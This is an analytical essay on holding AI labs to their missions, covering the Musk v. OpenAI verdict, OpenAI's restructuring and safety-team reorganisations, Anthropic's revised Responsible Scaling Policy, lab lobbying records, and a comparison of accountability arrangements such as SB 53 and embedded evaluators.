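Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, tried, as a donor, to enforce its original mission in court. He had given the nonprofit $38 million and accused its leaders of betraying its purpose by setting up a commercial arm. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims on May 18, 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

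The jury ruled against Musk because he sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue and did so in 2024, but the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

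Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" in a post quoted in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and vowed to appeal. DW reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem in enforcing a mission, because companies tend to drift away from their missions gradually. A donor may have too little evidence of a betrayal to sue over the first small change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. The two attorneys general avoided this by reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it happened.

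OpenAI has also reportedly dropped the word "safely" from the mission description in its tax filings. This change has limited importance because a tax filing doesn't bind the directors. In the agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation. When Delaware's Department of Justice announced its own terms, it described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and OpenAI accepted the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

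More importantly, the restructuring limited when the mission takes priority over profit, a change that comparing mission statements would not reveal. Under the old structure, Not For Private Gain points out, the mission took priority in every decision. It now does so only in decisions about safety and security. When OpenAI sets prices, sells advertising or lobbies against a law, its directors may weigh the mission against the shareholders' interests.

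### The teams OpenAI reorganised

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. It then dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July the company put its safety teams under an executive in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

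The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on August 18, in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Although the two accounts largely agree on who does the work, they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

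There are good arguments for both ways of organising safety work. A separate team can more easily oppose a launch, but it may get involved only after the important decisions about a model have been made, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains. TNW adds that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. So the company could still restrain itself, although it didn't say who had made the decision.

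OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission for these changes. The undertakings protect a committee of the nonprofit's board, but not the staff whose tests the committee relies on. The committee's members can't test a model for biological risks themselves, so their power to halt a release is of little use if nobody gives them a clear warning. The attorneys general could reduce this problem by asking for notice before OpenAI closes or merges a safety team, as they already do before a change of control.

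### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0. The company kept its existing protections, but its promise to delay a model now depended mostly on what competitors were doing. The table summarises the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

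| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | To match them, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safety measure that costs no more | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
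| A close rival has weak safety measures | To keep its existing protections, with no promise to delay |

People worried about an AI race fear the last situation most, and Anthropic says it is in danger of facing it. The leading American labs are so close together that Anthropic will seldom be clearly ahead, so its strongest promise is likely to apply only rarely.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change in an accompanying post. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company acting alone could meet some of the requirements planned for future models. According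 to the research organisation RAND, the security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, at first disliked it but later became more positive. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant a very expensive pause. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company won't keep.

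Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and it could in principle call a risk unacceptable in one of them and explain why it is going ahead anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to attract much less attention than a broken promise.

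Anthropic discloses much more under its new policy, but breaches are harder to identify because outsiders have to judge whether the company's argument is good enough. Under the old policy, they could ask whether Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards, and the answer would usually be yes or no.

Many people had taken the promise more seriously than its wording justified. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One reader replied that employees had explicitly called the policy binding on more than a dozen occasions. Those employees probably believed what they said. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments.

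In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it did so that autumn when it delayed its next model. Also in April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, the policy guaranteed such a review only if the report covered an extremely capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version.

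### Whether ethical promises keep regulation away

Critics of technology companies use the term "ethics washing" for voluntary principles that make laws look unnecessary. A lab that publishes a safety framework can tell lawmakers that it is already dealing with the problem. Labs say they want regulation, but general support doesn't commit them to anything, so their responses to specific laws are better evidence of whether they want it.

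OpenAI's early record fits the charge fairly well. In 2022, it argued to European officials that they shouldn't automatically treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the planned AI Act. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The company argued that the federal government should handle such matters. The governor vetoed the bill.

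Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It asked for changes to SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Once lawmakers made many of the changes, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, it endorsed California's SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic could support this law more easily because it already published such a framework and some of its competitors would have more work to do.

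Companies with no moral mission also lobby against rules that would cost them money, so this record can't show that ethical language helps to prevent laws. It may even have helped to bring some about. Anthropic points out that governments in California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks like those the labs first adopted voluntarily. A voluntary framework shows lawmakers that a rule is practical, and makes it harder for the companies that wrote one to call the rule impossible.

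Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also counts against the critics' view that the company is trying to keep regulators away. In it, Anthropic admitted that no single developer can keep the whole industry safe, and said that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. A company trying to avoid regulation wouldn't normally announce that its voluntary policy is not enough. But Williams and Freund think that Anthropic still lobbies less for stronger rules than its own reasoning calls for. A lab that cites weak regulation as a reason for weakening its own promises has a particular duty to argue for better regulation.

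### Comparing the ways to hold a lab to its mission

The table applies Bovens's questions to the main arrangements. In every case, the lab is the one that has to answer.

| Arrangement | Who can question the lab | About what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders with enough shares | Balancing profit and the public benefit | A lawsuit that is hard to win |
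| OpenAI's undertakings | Two attorneys general | Safety decisions, the mission and who controls the company | Court action |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees | Long-term conduct | Replacement of most directors |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Staff, the board and invited reviewers | Its own published plans | Mostly criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders the lab admits | Whatever the lab agrees to show them | Published findings |
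| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Publishing and following a safety framework | Fines |

Self-set commitments have advantages. The people who write them understand the technology and can change them within weeks when a new risk appears. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. But the lab is also, in Williams and Freund's words, "grading its own homework". It sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

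Embedded evaluators deal with part of this problem because they can see things the lab might have left out. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to accept them without waiting for its competitors, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A lab gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by pausing, and it can admit them without falling behind.

Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have an incentive to soften their criticism. Anthropic tries to reduce this incentive through its rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for its income. Reviewers may publish criticism of the company if they don't reveal confidential information. The rules are sensible, but Anthropic can change them and still chooses the reviewers, subject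 to the trustees' approval.

A statutory duty is harder to escape. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine is trivial at that scale, but an official finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules would be much more damaging.

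The developer also writes the framework that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a compliance document separate from its scaling policy, so it can be more ambitious in the policy than in the document it has to obey. This may encourage Anthropic to aim higher in public, but an outsider who wants to enforce a safety promise must first check which document contains the promise.

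Attorneys general can go to court but don't see the test results, and the evaluators who do have access can't impose penalties. A law could close this gap by giving approved evaluators the right to enter a lab, question its staff and report to an official who has to respond within a fixed time. METR's agreed terms left out how OpenAI's managers had handled the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but with such a right it could have asked about this.
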